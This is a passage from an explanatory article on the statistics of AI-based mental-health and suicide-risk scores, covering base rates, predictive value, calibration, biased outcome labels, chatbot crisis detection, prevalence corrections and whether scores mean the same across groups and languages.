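| Hospital-treated self-harm, case-control studies | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

The cohort figures are the better guide to practice because case-control studies can make the task too easy. One in the review, for example, compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. In the cohort studies, models missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models were no more accurate than traditional risk questionnaires.

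Newer methods have not clearly changed this. *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury* (Wen, Luo and Wang, 2026) found a pooled AUC of 0.83 for models that combine several algorithms. One of the most recent studies in Spittal and colleagues' review used the TransformEHR model to predict suicide within 180 days among American veterans who had been psychiatric inpatients. The model had a true positive rate of 45 percent and a true negative rate of 96 percent, but only 1.6 percent of the veterans it flagged died by suicide in that time.

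### Why most flagged people are false alarms

The low predictive values follow mainly from the base rate. About 0.5 percent of patients die by suicide in the year after leaving a psychiatric ward. Suppose a score for these patients has a true positive rate of 80 percent and a true negative rate of 95 percent, which is better than the pooled cohort results. Among 10,000 patients, it would give these results:

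| | Die by suicide within a year | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 498 | 538 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,452 | 9,462 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 538 flagged patients, about 7 percent, are real cases. The score wrongly flags just 5 percent of the patients without the outcome, but there are 199 of them for every patient who dies. Its accuracy is 94.9 percent, lower than the 99.5 percent that would result from flagging nobody.

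The same calculation is shorter in odds. The likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the share of non-cases that the score flags, here 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it:

1 to 199 × 16 = 16 to 199, or 7.4 percent

The models that Spittal and colleagues pooled had likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. The table applies ratios of 10 and 16 to four groups from their review.

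| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Predictive value, ratio of 10 | Predictive value, ratio of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 25% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 75% |

A study's predictive value means little unless the reader knows how common the outcome was in its sample. One case-control study of children in emergency departments had a predictive value of 90 percent, but 47 percent of the children were cases. At a base rate of 2 percent, the same true positive and true negative rates would give a predictive value of about 18 percent.

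Shortening the prediction period makes a warning more useful but lowers the base rate. About 6.5 percent of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric ward, compared with 2.1 percent in the first four weeks. A score with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a predictive value of 58 percent for the year and 30 percent for the four weeks.

The 7 percent figure still has value. It is about 15 times the base rate, and a 7 percent chance of dying within a year would worry any doctor. But it is a mistake to assume that a flagged patient will attempt suicide or that an unflagged patient is safe. In the example, 10 of the 50 deaths occur among unflagged patients.

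### Right order, wrong probabilities

The AUC does not measure whether predicted probabilities are calibrated. A prediction of 7 percent is calibrated if about 7 percent of the people who receive it go on to have the outcome. Multiplying every prediction by four would not change the AUC, but a patient with a 2 percent risk would appear to have an 8 percent risk. If a hospital offers intensive treatment above 5 percent, this error would change who gets treatment.

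A common training method causes errors much larger than this. Because real cases are rare, developers sometimes train a model on a sample with equal numbers of cases and non-cases. The model then learns probabilities for a world in which half of all people have the outcome. If it is well calibrated for that artificial sample, the correction is:

real odds = predicted odds × (odds of the outcome in reality / odds in the training sample)

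With a base rate of 0.5 percent, the last term is (1/199) / 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 80 percent has predicted odds of 4 to 1, so the real odds are 4 to 199 and the real risk is about 2 percent. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had used balancing methods for 41 of the 167 models and had corrected the resulting probabilities in only one of them.

Developers had checked calibration for only 15 of the 167 models. Where other researchers checked it later, the results varied. Simon and colleagues' two models of suicide death ranked patients well, but some predictions for the highest-risk 0.5 percent were two to four times too high. A model by Walsh and colleagues had extremely poor calibration in two tests on new data. In one of these tests, calibration improved after researchers adjusted the model's probabilities to fit local outcomes. This adjustment, called recalibration,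 needs enough recorded outcomes at the new site.

Good calibration is not enough to validate a risk score. If 0.5 percent of discharged patients had the outcome, a model that gave every patient a risk of 0.5 percent would be perfectly calibrated but useless. For rare events, a calibrated model will seldom give anyone a high risk. OxMIS, which predicts suicide within a year among people with severe mental illness, had good overall calibration in two tests on new data. In one of them, it gave only 1.3 percent of people a risk above 5 percent.

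### When the record is not the event

Calibration and predictive value both depend on someone having recorded the outcome correctly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software was supposed to identify patients with complex health needs, but it predicted health costs. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and at the same score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The software could predict costs accurately and still misstate need, because the error was in the choice of outcome.

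Criminal justice tools that use arrests as a proxy for crimes have a similar problem. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, in *On the validity of arrest as a proxy for offense*, studied violent offenses in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. The chance that an offense led to an arrest varied widely by place and type of offense. Racial differences in that chance varied in size and direction, so no single correction would make arrests an accurate measure of offenses. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, point out that most tests of these tools for racial bias treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending.

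For self-harm, the usual outcome is a diagnostic code in a hospital record. Someone who self-harms but never goes to hospital, or whose doctor records only "poisoning", counts as a non-case. Suppose that 2 percent of people in each of two towns harm themselves in a year, and that hospitals record 80 percent of these cases in one town and 40 percent in the other. The recorded rates will be 1.6 and 0.8 percent. A model that fits these records perfectly will assign twice the risk to people in the first town, and a calibration check against the same records will not reveal the error. To detect it, researchers would need another source, such as a confidential survey, which would also be incomplete.

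Researchers using past records can also misjudge when a prediction was possible. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe models that used data collected right up to a suicide attempt, or that set the prediction date by counting backward from the attempt. Nobody can do this for a current patient, because it isn't known whether or when an attempt will happen. Information about the outcome leaks into these models even if the researchers split patients correctly between training and test sets.

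### When help prevents the outcome

If a manager sees a high risk of sick leave, lightens the employee's workload and the employee stays well, the prediction will look like a false alarm in the payroll records. Similarly, suppose a hospital flags 1,000 patients, 74 of whom would have harmed themselves without extra help, and the help prevents half of these cases. The predictive value falls from 7.4 to 3.7 percent, and a calibrated model seems to overestimate risk twofold. An auditor who looks only at the outcomes cannot distinguish this success from a model that overestimated risk, followed by help that had no effect. A developer who retrains the model on these outcomes will make it underestimate the risk such patients face without help.

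One way around this is to run the software silently for a trial period, scoring patients without showing the scores to anyone who treats them. Researchers then compare the scores with what happened. This shows how well the model predicts events under existing care, not without any care, because clinicians will still notice and help some of the patients who score high. It also raises an ethical problem if the software detects an immediate danger that the staff have missed. Running the model on old records avoids that problem, but researchers must use only information that was available at the time.

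To test whether the score helps patients, researchers can randomly assign clinics to see the scores or not, then compare how many patients harm themselves. Silent running cannot test this because clinicians never see the scores. The scores cannot affect outcomes in clinics where they are hidden, so the same trial can also test calibration.

To test the claim that high scorers need help, researchers could randomly assign help to people with high, medium and low scores. If people with medium scores benefit most, the score may predict events correctly and still be a poor way to choose whom to treat.

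Such trials must be very large when the outcome is rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in suicide from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, a trial that randomized individual patients would need about 70,000 people in each group. Detecting the same relative fall in self-harm, from 6.5 to 5.2 percent, would take about 5,100 in each. A trial that randomized whole clinics would usually need more people, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. Seyedsalehi and colleagues call for research on how promising models affect clinical decisions and patients' outcomes.

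### Can a cheap response justify false alarms?

A predictive value of 7 percent would be far too low for forced hospital admission, but it might be enough for a phone call. The score in the earlier example produced about 12 false alarms for each real case, so responding to every flag is worthwhile if the benefit to one real case outweighs the harm and cost of 12 unnecessary responses. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which a program of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective with a true positive rate of only 17 percent, if the true negative rate was 95 percent. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, required 36 percent. The pooled cohort results exceed both figures.

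Spittal and colleagues still advise against using scores to allocate care, because more than half of the people who later harm themselves would score below the threshold and receive none. For patients treated in hospital for self-harm, they recommend assessing everyone's needs and offering everyone effective aftercare. Seyedsalehi and colleagues reply that services with limited resources have to set priorities, and that clinicians now do so by subjective judgment alone. They consider blanket pessimism about the models unjustified.

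The two reviews report similar overall discrimination, so they disagree mostly about what the score would replace. If a hospital can help everyone, a score that excludes people does harm. If the hospital can't help everyone, it is fair to compare the score with a clinician's unaided choice, and the score could still be better even with many false alarms.

Even responses that take little effort add up when a model flags many people. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* presents a model for people receiving treatment for opioid dependence in New South Wales. The model would flag about 5,160 of 28,000 people each month, about 450 of whom had not been flagged the month before. That is less work than screening all 28,000, as the paper argues, but staff who call the same people every month and rarely find a crisis may stop taking the flags seriously.

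The response can also do harm. A person who learns that honest answers lead to a call from a stranger may stop answering honestly. In the burnout case, a false alarm sent to a manager could hurt the employee's chances of promotion, and a later correction might not undo the damage.

### Chatbots that flag users in crisis

Companies now run such systems on ordinary conversations, usually to detect a present state. Their test results look much better than those for predicting suicide, partly because a person who writes about wanting to die has supplied the main evidence. But the predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real, still depends on the base rate. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a true positive rate of 96.7 percent and a true negative rate of 97.8 percent for suicide, with a predictive value of 87.5 percent. These figures imply that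 about 14 percent of the test examples were real cases. If 1 percent were, the same error rates would give a predictive value of about 31 percent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal plans or intent. At that base rate, the predictive value would be about 6 percent.

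*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct estimate from real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. A language model had checked the conversations for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed 600 of them, chosen at random, without seeing its verdicts. The clinicians found six real cases. The model had flagged all six and five other conversations, so 55 percent of its flags were correct (its positive predictive value). This is a strong result for a base rate of 1 percent, but with only six cases the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 54 to 100 percent for the true positive rate and from about 23 to 83 percent for the predictive value.

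Reviewers of a conversation can confirm only what the user wrote. Glasner and colleagues also had clinicians contact the users. On test dialogues, their classifier detected all 58 cases of active suicidal thinking and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 other dialogues, though the comparison left out ambiguous ones. In the second phase of the study, 172 of 650 participants set off at least one alert, most often through their questionnaire answers. Clinicians reached 73 of them. Of the 71 completed assessments, 30 were negative, 40 were positive without current thoughts of suicide, and one found immediate danger. Because 50 of the 71 followed questionnaire answers, these results reflect the whole alert system more than the classifier. They also leave out the participants clinicians could not reach, who may have been in more or less danger.

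The single urgent case shows how hard it is to confirm even a present risk. The participant texted a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The clinician contacted a county crisis service, and the police visited. The participant then denied any suicidal intent. The danger may have passed, or the participant may have been unwilling to admit it to the police.

Seven participants who had set off alerts gave interviews. They generally appreciated the contact, but several were surprised by it even though the app had warned them, and one felt uncomfortable giving an emergency contact's number to an unexpected caller. People who ignored the calls might have been less positive. Responses without human contact can also harm users. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* cites a study in which safety features did so by ending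 therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

A second check before any intrusive step can limit false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative whom the user has chosen. Automated monitoring flags a conversation, and trained staff review it before ChatGPT sends a short notice without any of the user's messages. Suppose both checks have the rates from the hospital example, 80 and 95 percent, and make independent errors. Adding the second check would raise the predictive value from 7 to 56 percent, but it would also raise the number of missed cases from 10 to 18 out of 50. The gain in predictive value would be smaller if an ambiguous message misled both the software and the reviewer.

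OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not exactly reflect what the user is experiencing, but its announcement gives no estimate of how often this happens. The feature's coverage is also uncertain. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a company spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and that those who have never told anyone about such thoughts may be reluctant to sign up. If so, the feature would miss some of the people who most need it, even if the software and reviewers accurately judged their conversations.

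## Can imperfect scores give correct averages and trends?

Many uses of AI scores don't require a judgment about any one person. An employer might want to measure a department's average burnout, a chatbot company might want to estimate the share of its users in distress, and a clinic might want to check whether a new app has improved its patients' mood. A score that is too noisy for decisions about one employee can still give an accurate average for 10,000, but only if the individual errors cancel out.

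### When individual errors cancel

Suppose a model scores mood from 0 to 10 and is typically off by 2 points, as often too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average of n people's scores is 2/√n, which is 0.2 points for 100 people and 0.02 for 10,000. If the model also scores everyone 0.5 points too high, the average will be about 0.5 points too high however many people it covers. Errors in one direction can be large. In Loweimi and colleagues' lockdown study, they were large for the models, which all underestimated participants' average wellbeing.

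A constant error cancels out when scores are compared. If the model scores employees 0.5 points too high in both January and December, it still gets the change right. The comparison fails if the error changes, for example because the vendor updates the model. An app that teaches people to write more cheerfully could also raise their scores without improving their mood.

Changing the cutoff can also create a false trend. Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to look for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 10,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. The model flagged 576 in September and 224 in December, an apparent fall of 61 percent. But the researchers ran the model four times on each conversation, and a flag required one positive run in September and three in December. Under December's rule, the September count would have been 258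 and the fall only 13 percent.

Errors in yes-or-no labels cancel out in the total when there are as many false alarms as missed cases. If 20 of 100 people are depressed, a classifier that misses five of them and wrongly flags five others still counts 20. With the same error rates, it would flag about 69 people in a group of 1,000 where only ten are depressed.

Good accuracy does not guarantee this balance. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier suggestion that 70 percent accuracy may be enough for some analyses of whole populations. They used Flan-UL2, an older language model, to estimate how common each category was in 17 collections of text. Its misinformation labels were 78 percent accurate, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. Its emotion labels were only 70 percent accurate,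 yet its estimates for the six emotions were off by just 2 points on average.

### Correcting the count of a rare state

Researchers who know a classifier's error rates can correct its total. The people it flags include real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = true positive rate × true prevalence + (1 − true negative rate) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to labels from language models:

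true prevalence = (flagged share + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.15 percent of a chatbot's users. The table shows the corrected prevalence for different error rates.

| True negative rate | True positive rate 60% | True positive rate 80% | True positive rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% | 0.19% | 0.16% |
| 99.95% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
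| 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| 99.85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.8% | −0.08% | −0.06% | −0.05% |

The negative prevalence in the last row is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. A classifier with a true negative rate of 99.8 percent would wrongly flag about 0.2 percent of users, which is more than the total it flagged. With a true positive rate of 80 percent, lowering the true negative rate from 99.95 to 99.85 percent reduces the estimated prevalence from 0.13 percent to zero. When a state is rare, a tiny uncertainty about false alarms therefore changes the estimate more than even a large uncertainty about missed cases.

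Measuring false alarms this precisely takes a lot of labeling. If a classifier makes no false alarms among n people without the condition, the 95 percent upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 percent would therefore take about 6,000 non-cases with no errors. By comparison, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 non-cases to check a model that judged whether items from different peer reviews were similar. The model got 91 right, so its false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 9 percent. That rate may be acceptable for a common category, but it would be far too high for one that applies to 0.15 percent of people.

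In the Ash data, this uncertainty leaves a wide range of possible prevalences. In the clinicians' review of 600 random conversations, the model had caught all six real cases and raised five false alarms. Correcting the 2.24 percent flagged in December for those error rates gives a prevalence of 1.4 percent. The confidence interval for the true negative rate runs from 98.1 to 99.7 percent, and using those limits instead gives prevalences of 0.35 and 1.9 percent. The clinicians' 600 labels alone give an estimate of 1 percent, with an interval from about 0.4 to 2.2 percent, so the model's verdicts on 10,000 more conversations added little precision.

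The correction cannot help if a classifier flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. It flagged nothing in one batch, so its output could not be used to tell how many faults the batch contained. Even when there are flags, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable if its denominator is small, which happens when a classifier flags cases only slightly more often than non-cases.

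Imperfect classification also makes trends look smaller. With a true positive rate of 80 percent and a true negative rate of 99.95 percent, a doubling of the true prevalence from 0.10 to 0.20 percent would look like a rise from 0.13 to 0.21 percent.

### How many chatbot users are in distress?

OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT users in October 2025.

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
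|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one category, so the shares cannot be added together to get a total. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) cites the 0.15 percent share for suicidal planning or intent alongside an estimated 800 million weekly users. That share would be about 1.2 million people a week.

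To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress, had outside experts review its definitions, and looked for matching conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. It called the results an initial analysis that might change substantially. It also said that finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms, as in testing for a rare disease.

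The announcement does not give the system's true positive rate, true negative rate or margin of error, or state whether OpenAI corrected the shares for false alarms. If 0.15 percent is the uncorrected flagged share and the true positive rate is 80 percent, the actual number of people could be about 1.5 million with no false alarms, 1 million with a true negative rate of 99.95 percent, or 500,000 with a rate of 99.9 percent.

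OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, but this doesn't show whether they would agree that a user was suicidal or manic. These percentages also include agreement by chance. If half the responses were desirable, raters who guessed would agree 50 percent of the time, so 71 to 77 percent would correspond to a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.54.

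An error rate per conversation can also be misleading when the estimate counts users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations, and each user has ten conversations a week. If the errors are independent, about one user in 1,000 will get a false flag that week. If 0.15 percent of users were flagged in total, about two-thirds of them would have been flagged by mistake.

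Even a perfect count would describe only what people write to ChatGPT. It would miss users who hide their suicidal plans, and it could include some who are writing fiction or asking on behalf of a friend.

OpenAI's later updates do not provide a trend. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives a larger user base of more than 900 million people a week. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, describes how ChatGPT now connects warning signs from separate conversations. Neither gives new shares. If OpenAI also connected conversations when counting distress, the reported share could rise with no change in its users. OpenAI had warned in October 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable. Its first report on teenagers, from October 2026, includes estimates of how long they use ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告*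 (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That account mentions no estimate of distress.

Anthropic has studied a broader category, conversations in which people seek support, advice or companionship from its chatbot Claude. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that these made up 2.9 percent of use. Anthropic randomly sampled about 4.5 million conversations, so sampling error is negligible. Classification error may not be negligible, since wrongly including just 1 percent of other conversations would account for about a third of the 2.9 percent.

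The study also found that users' messages often became more positive during these conversations. This could mean that people felt better, became more polite as they said goodbye, or had finished describing the problem. Miles McCain, an Anthropic researcher, told Axios that the company could not claim lasting emotional benefits. To test for them, researchers could randomly offer some people access to the chatbot and ask everyone about their mood weeks later.

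Outsiders can rarely check such figures because the companies hold the conversations. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude usage data, and Transluce, a research organization, released a dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. To check an estimate of distress, outsiders would need clinicians to label a random sample of conversations, including ones the company had not flagged.

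### Correcting an average with an audited sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects an average without estimating separate error rates. Researchers score everyone with the model, measure a random sample with a better method, and add the average difference:

corrected mean = model's mean for everyone + mean of (better measure − model's score) in the sample

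Suppose a model gives 10,000 employees an average burnout score of 6.2. The employer asks 200 of them, chosen at random, to complete a confidential questionnaire scored on the same scale. Their questionnaire scores average 0.5 points lower than the model's scores for the same people, so the corrected mean is 6.2 − 0.5 = 5.7.

If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.2 points. If questionnaire scores have a standard deviation of 2, the 200 questionnaires alone would give a margin of about 0.3. The model's scores add as much precision as about 150 more questionnaires. If the differences varied more than the questionnaire scores did, including the model's scores would make the estimate less precise. A later version of the method avoids this by giving an uninformative model less weight.

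For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. But prediction-powered inference needs a new audit for each population. The Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse error rates from another setting, though this is safe only if the classifier's error rates are the same in both.

A simple random audit works poorly for rare states, because 600 users would include about one case at a prevalence of 0.15 percent. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, lets researchers audit some cases more often than others, as long as they know each case's probability of selection. Each audited case gets a corrected label:

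corrected label = model's prediction + (expert's label − model's prediction) / probability of selection

Cases outside the audit keep the model's prediction. Researchers can then average the labels or use them in a regression, for example to estimate a product's effect on mood. The results are unbiased in large samples even if the model's predictions are badly biased, because the researchers control which cases enter the audit.

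Suppose a company has a million users and its classifier flags 1,500. Clinicians review 500 of the flagged users and confirm 300, which implies 900 real cases among the 1,500. They also review 5,000 of the 998,500 unflagged users and find one case, which stands for about 200. The estimated total is 1,100 cases, or 0.11 percent of users. Reviewing the flagged users leaves little uncertainty about false alarms, but the number of missed cases is still uncertain. Finding one case in 5,000 is consistent with anywhere from about 5 to 1,100 missed cases, and narrowing that range would take many more reviews.

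Egami and colleagues tested the method with 100 expert labels per dataset. For misinformation, the correction reduced the typical error in the estimated share from 9.2 percentage points to 4.3, compared with 5.0 when they used the expert labels alone. For emotion, where the model's errors already nearly canceled, the correction increased the typical error from 2.9 to 3.2 points because the small set of expert labels added random error. But researchers would need expert labels to know that the model's errors nearly canceled.

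Measuring a trend requires repeated audits. If the model's mean rises from 6.2 to 6.5 over a year while the average difference changes from −0.5 to −0.8, the corrected mean is 5.7 both times and burnout has not changed. An audit can also be biased if some people don't respond. If exhausted employees ignore the questionnaire, the sample is no longer random and the correction will be wrong. The clinicians in Glasner and colleagues' chatbot study had this problem because they could not reach most of the people who had set off alerts.

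### Different models, different conclusions

Without an audit, a study's conclusion can depend on which model the researchers choose. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. The best models' labels led to different conclusions than human labels did for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and the smallest models' labels did so for about half.

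A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing among models and prompts. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, and a significant effect in the wrong direction for 68 percent of those with a real effect. On average, the choice of prompt had little effect on the risk of a wrong conclusion, explaining less than 1 percent of its variation. But trying several prompts and reporting only one gave researchers many chances to find the result they wanted. Publishing the choice of model and prompt before the analysis would prevent this.

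These models are now old, and the tasks were mostly about subjects such as political ideology. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but accuracy explained only 8 percent of the variation in risk. Results near the threshold for statistical significance were the most likely to be wrong, and an app's effect on wellbeing could easily be small enough to fall near it.

Baumann and colleagues also found that statistical corrections like Egami and colleagues' method reduced false positives to the expected rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Much of this increase occurred because 100 or even 1,000 human labels provide little information about a small effect. The uncorrected analyses found more real effects partly because they treated the models' labels as error-free.

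### The limit set by the reference label

Both correction methods remove error relative to the reference label, the better measure that researchers use in the audit. If the 200 employees understate their exhaustion, the corrected mean of 5.7 estimates what all 10,000 would admit on the questionnaire. If observers rate the employees from video instead, the corrected mean estimates how burned out the whole workforce would look to them. A larger audit would narrow the margin of error around the same wrong value.

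Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate expert labels, which may not be obtainable in some settings. For burnout or depression, every available reference measure is imperfect. An employer could audit the same people with both a confidential questionnaire and a clinical interview, then calculate a corrected mean from each. If the two means were 5.7 and 4.9, the 0.8-point gap would be much larger than the 0.2-point margin of error, and the employer would have to decide which measure is closer to its own definition of burnout.

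## Does a score keep its meaning across groups and once it is used?

Correcting a model's average error across a whole workforce can still leave the scores of every group in it wrong. Suppose a third of employees get burnout scores 1.5 points too high because they write in a second language and the model treats their short sentences as a sign of burnout. Everyone else's scores are right on average. An audit will find that the model's overall mean is 0.5 points too high. Subtracting 0.5 from every score fixes the mean, but second-language writers still score 1 point too high, and their colleagues now score 0.5 points too low on average.

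### When the same state gets different scores

Measurement invariance is the property that people in the same state get the same expected score whatever group they belong to. A simple model shows how it can fail:

score = intercept + loading × state + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose state is zero. The loading is how many points the score rises when the state rises by one point. The error averages zero, but its spread can vary. In the table, the intercept is 0 and the loading is 1 for first-language writers. The other two columns show what could happen with second-language writers.

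| Actual burnout | First-language writers | Second-language writers, higher intercept (1.5 + state) | Second-language writers, lower loading (2 + 0.6 × state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 9.5 | 6.8 |

Suppose the manager meets with anyone who scores 7 or more, and two employees have a burnout level of 6. With the higher intercept, the second-language writer scores 7.5 and gets a meeting, while the colleague scores 6 and doesn't. The lower loading could arise if second-language writers keep their messages formal and careful regardless of how they feel. The manager would then overlook a second-language writer with a burnout level of 8.

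The error can also differ between groups. Suppose two people from different groups both have a burnout level of 5 and an expected score of 5. If errors in the first person's group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that person has about a 2 percent chance of scoring 7 or more. If the standard deviation in the second person's group is 2, the chance is about 16 percent. William Meredith's strict 1993 definition of invariance therefore requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same for people in the same state. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes a weaker form, metric invariance, which requires only equal loadings. A score with metric invariance can show whether burnout changed more in one group than in another, but not which group is more burned out.

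Comparing two groups' average scores does not show whether invariance holds. If both groups have an average burnout level of 5, the lower loading in the table still gives both an average score of 5, but the scores are wrong for almost everyone in the second group whose level isn't 5. Averages can also differ when invariance holds, since night-shift workers may really be more burned out than their colleagues.

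Equal accuracy across groups can also mislead, because the errors can differ. Suppose each of two groups has 100 people, 20 of them burned out, and a classifier is 90 percent accurate in both. It could make ten false alarms and miss nobody in one group, but miss ten of the 20 real cases and make no false alarms in the other. Equal correlations with a questionnaire don't show that scores are comparable either, because a higher intercept in one group raises everyone's score there without changing the correlation.

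A direct test compares the scores of people from different groups who are in the same state. To find such people, researchers need a measure of the state that is itself invariant across groups, and the questionnaires they would normally use may not be.

### The same depression in different words

The best-known evidence comes from *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024), which studied 868 Facebook users in the United States. Half were Black and half were White, and the two groups were similar in age and gender. Participants completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their status updates with the researchers.

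Earlier research had linked depression to frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". Rai and colleagues found this link among White participants, but Black participants used these words more often overall and at about the same rate however depressed they were. A score based on these words would therefore have a higher intercept and a loading near zero for Black users. Five of 23 depression-related topics, including self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, were also linked to depression only among White participants.

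The researchers then trained separate models on each group and tested both models on each group. The table shows the correlations with PHQ-9 scores.

| Model trained on | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

In this study, a model trained only on Black participants did no better for them than one trained only on White participants. A second set of models, which used embeddings instead of word counts and topics, showed the same pattern. The usual remedy for a model that works badly for a group is to train it on more people from that group, and this might still help with a much larger sample, since the training samples here were small.

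If the PHQ-9 were less reliable for Black participants, any score would correlate less with it in that group. This could explain part of the difference in correlations, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Assuming a reliability of 0.88 for White participants, the PHQ-9's reliability for Black participants would have to be about 0.10 to reduce a correlation of 0.39 to 0.13.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black users' language, or may show in features they did not examine, such as tone or speaking rate. Their comparison also cannot separate race from dialect, or from differences in what people are willing to post in front of family and friends. Current language models use far more context than the models in the study did and might detect signs that those models missed. A vendor would have to show this by testing its score on people from each group, because overall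 accuracy could be respectable even if the score gave an employer almost no information about some of its staff.

Facial scores can fail in the same ways. The software in Choi and colleagues' study mistook naturally large eyes for fear, which raised the intercept for people with such eyes. If East Asian participants dampen their expressions, as the review of cultural differences found, a score based on expression intensity would have a lower loading for them.

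### The same words in another language

Groups can also get different scores because a model treats equivalent text differently. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) tested this by giving GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same material in English and Chinese. In one task, the models rated the severity of depression in social media posts on four levels. Both tended to give lower ratings in Chinese, so they underestimated severity more often in that language.

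In another task, the models had to detect stigmatizing remarks about mental illness. GPT-4o found 47 percent of these in English and 43 percent in Chinese. Overall accuracy was lower in Chinese by 2 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 5 for Qwen3. The differences are modest, and both models are now old. But an employer that used such a model to score depression in two countries could conclude that its Chinese-speaking staff were less depressed when only the language differed.

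Xu and Hu suggest that a model working in a given language reflects the social attitudes in that language's training texts. The models also gave more stigmatizing answers to psychological questionnaires in Chinese, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The posts and conversations were machine translations from English. Checks by another model, and some by hand, confirmed that the meaning had survived, but subtle signs of severity could still have been lost.

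Testing with translated text holds the content constant, so it evaluates only the model. Chinese speakers may also describe distress differently, for example by mentioning physical symptoms more often, and a translated English post would not show this. A vendor would therefore need to test both translated text and text from native speakers whose depression has been assessed in another way.

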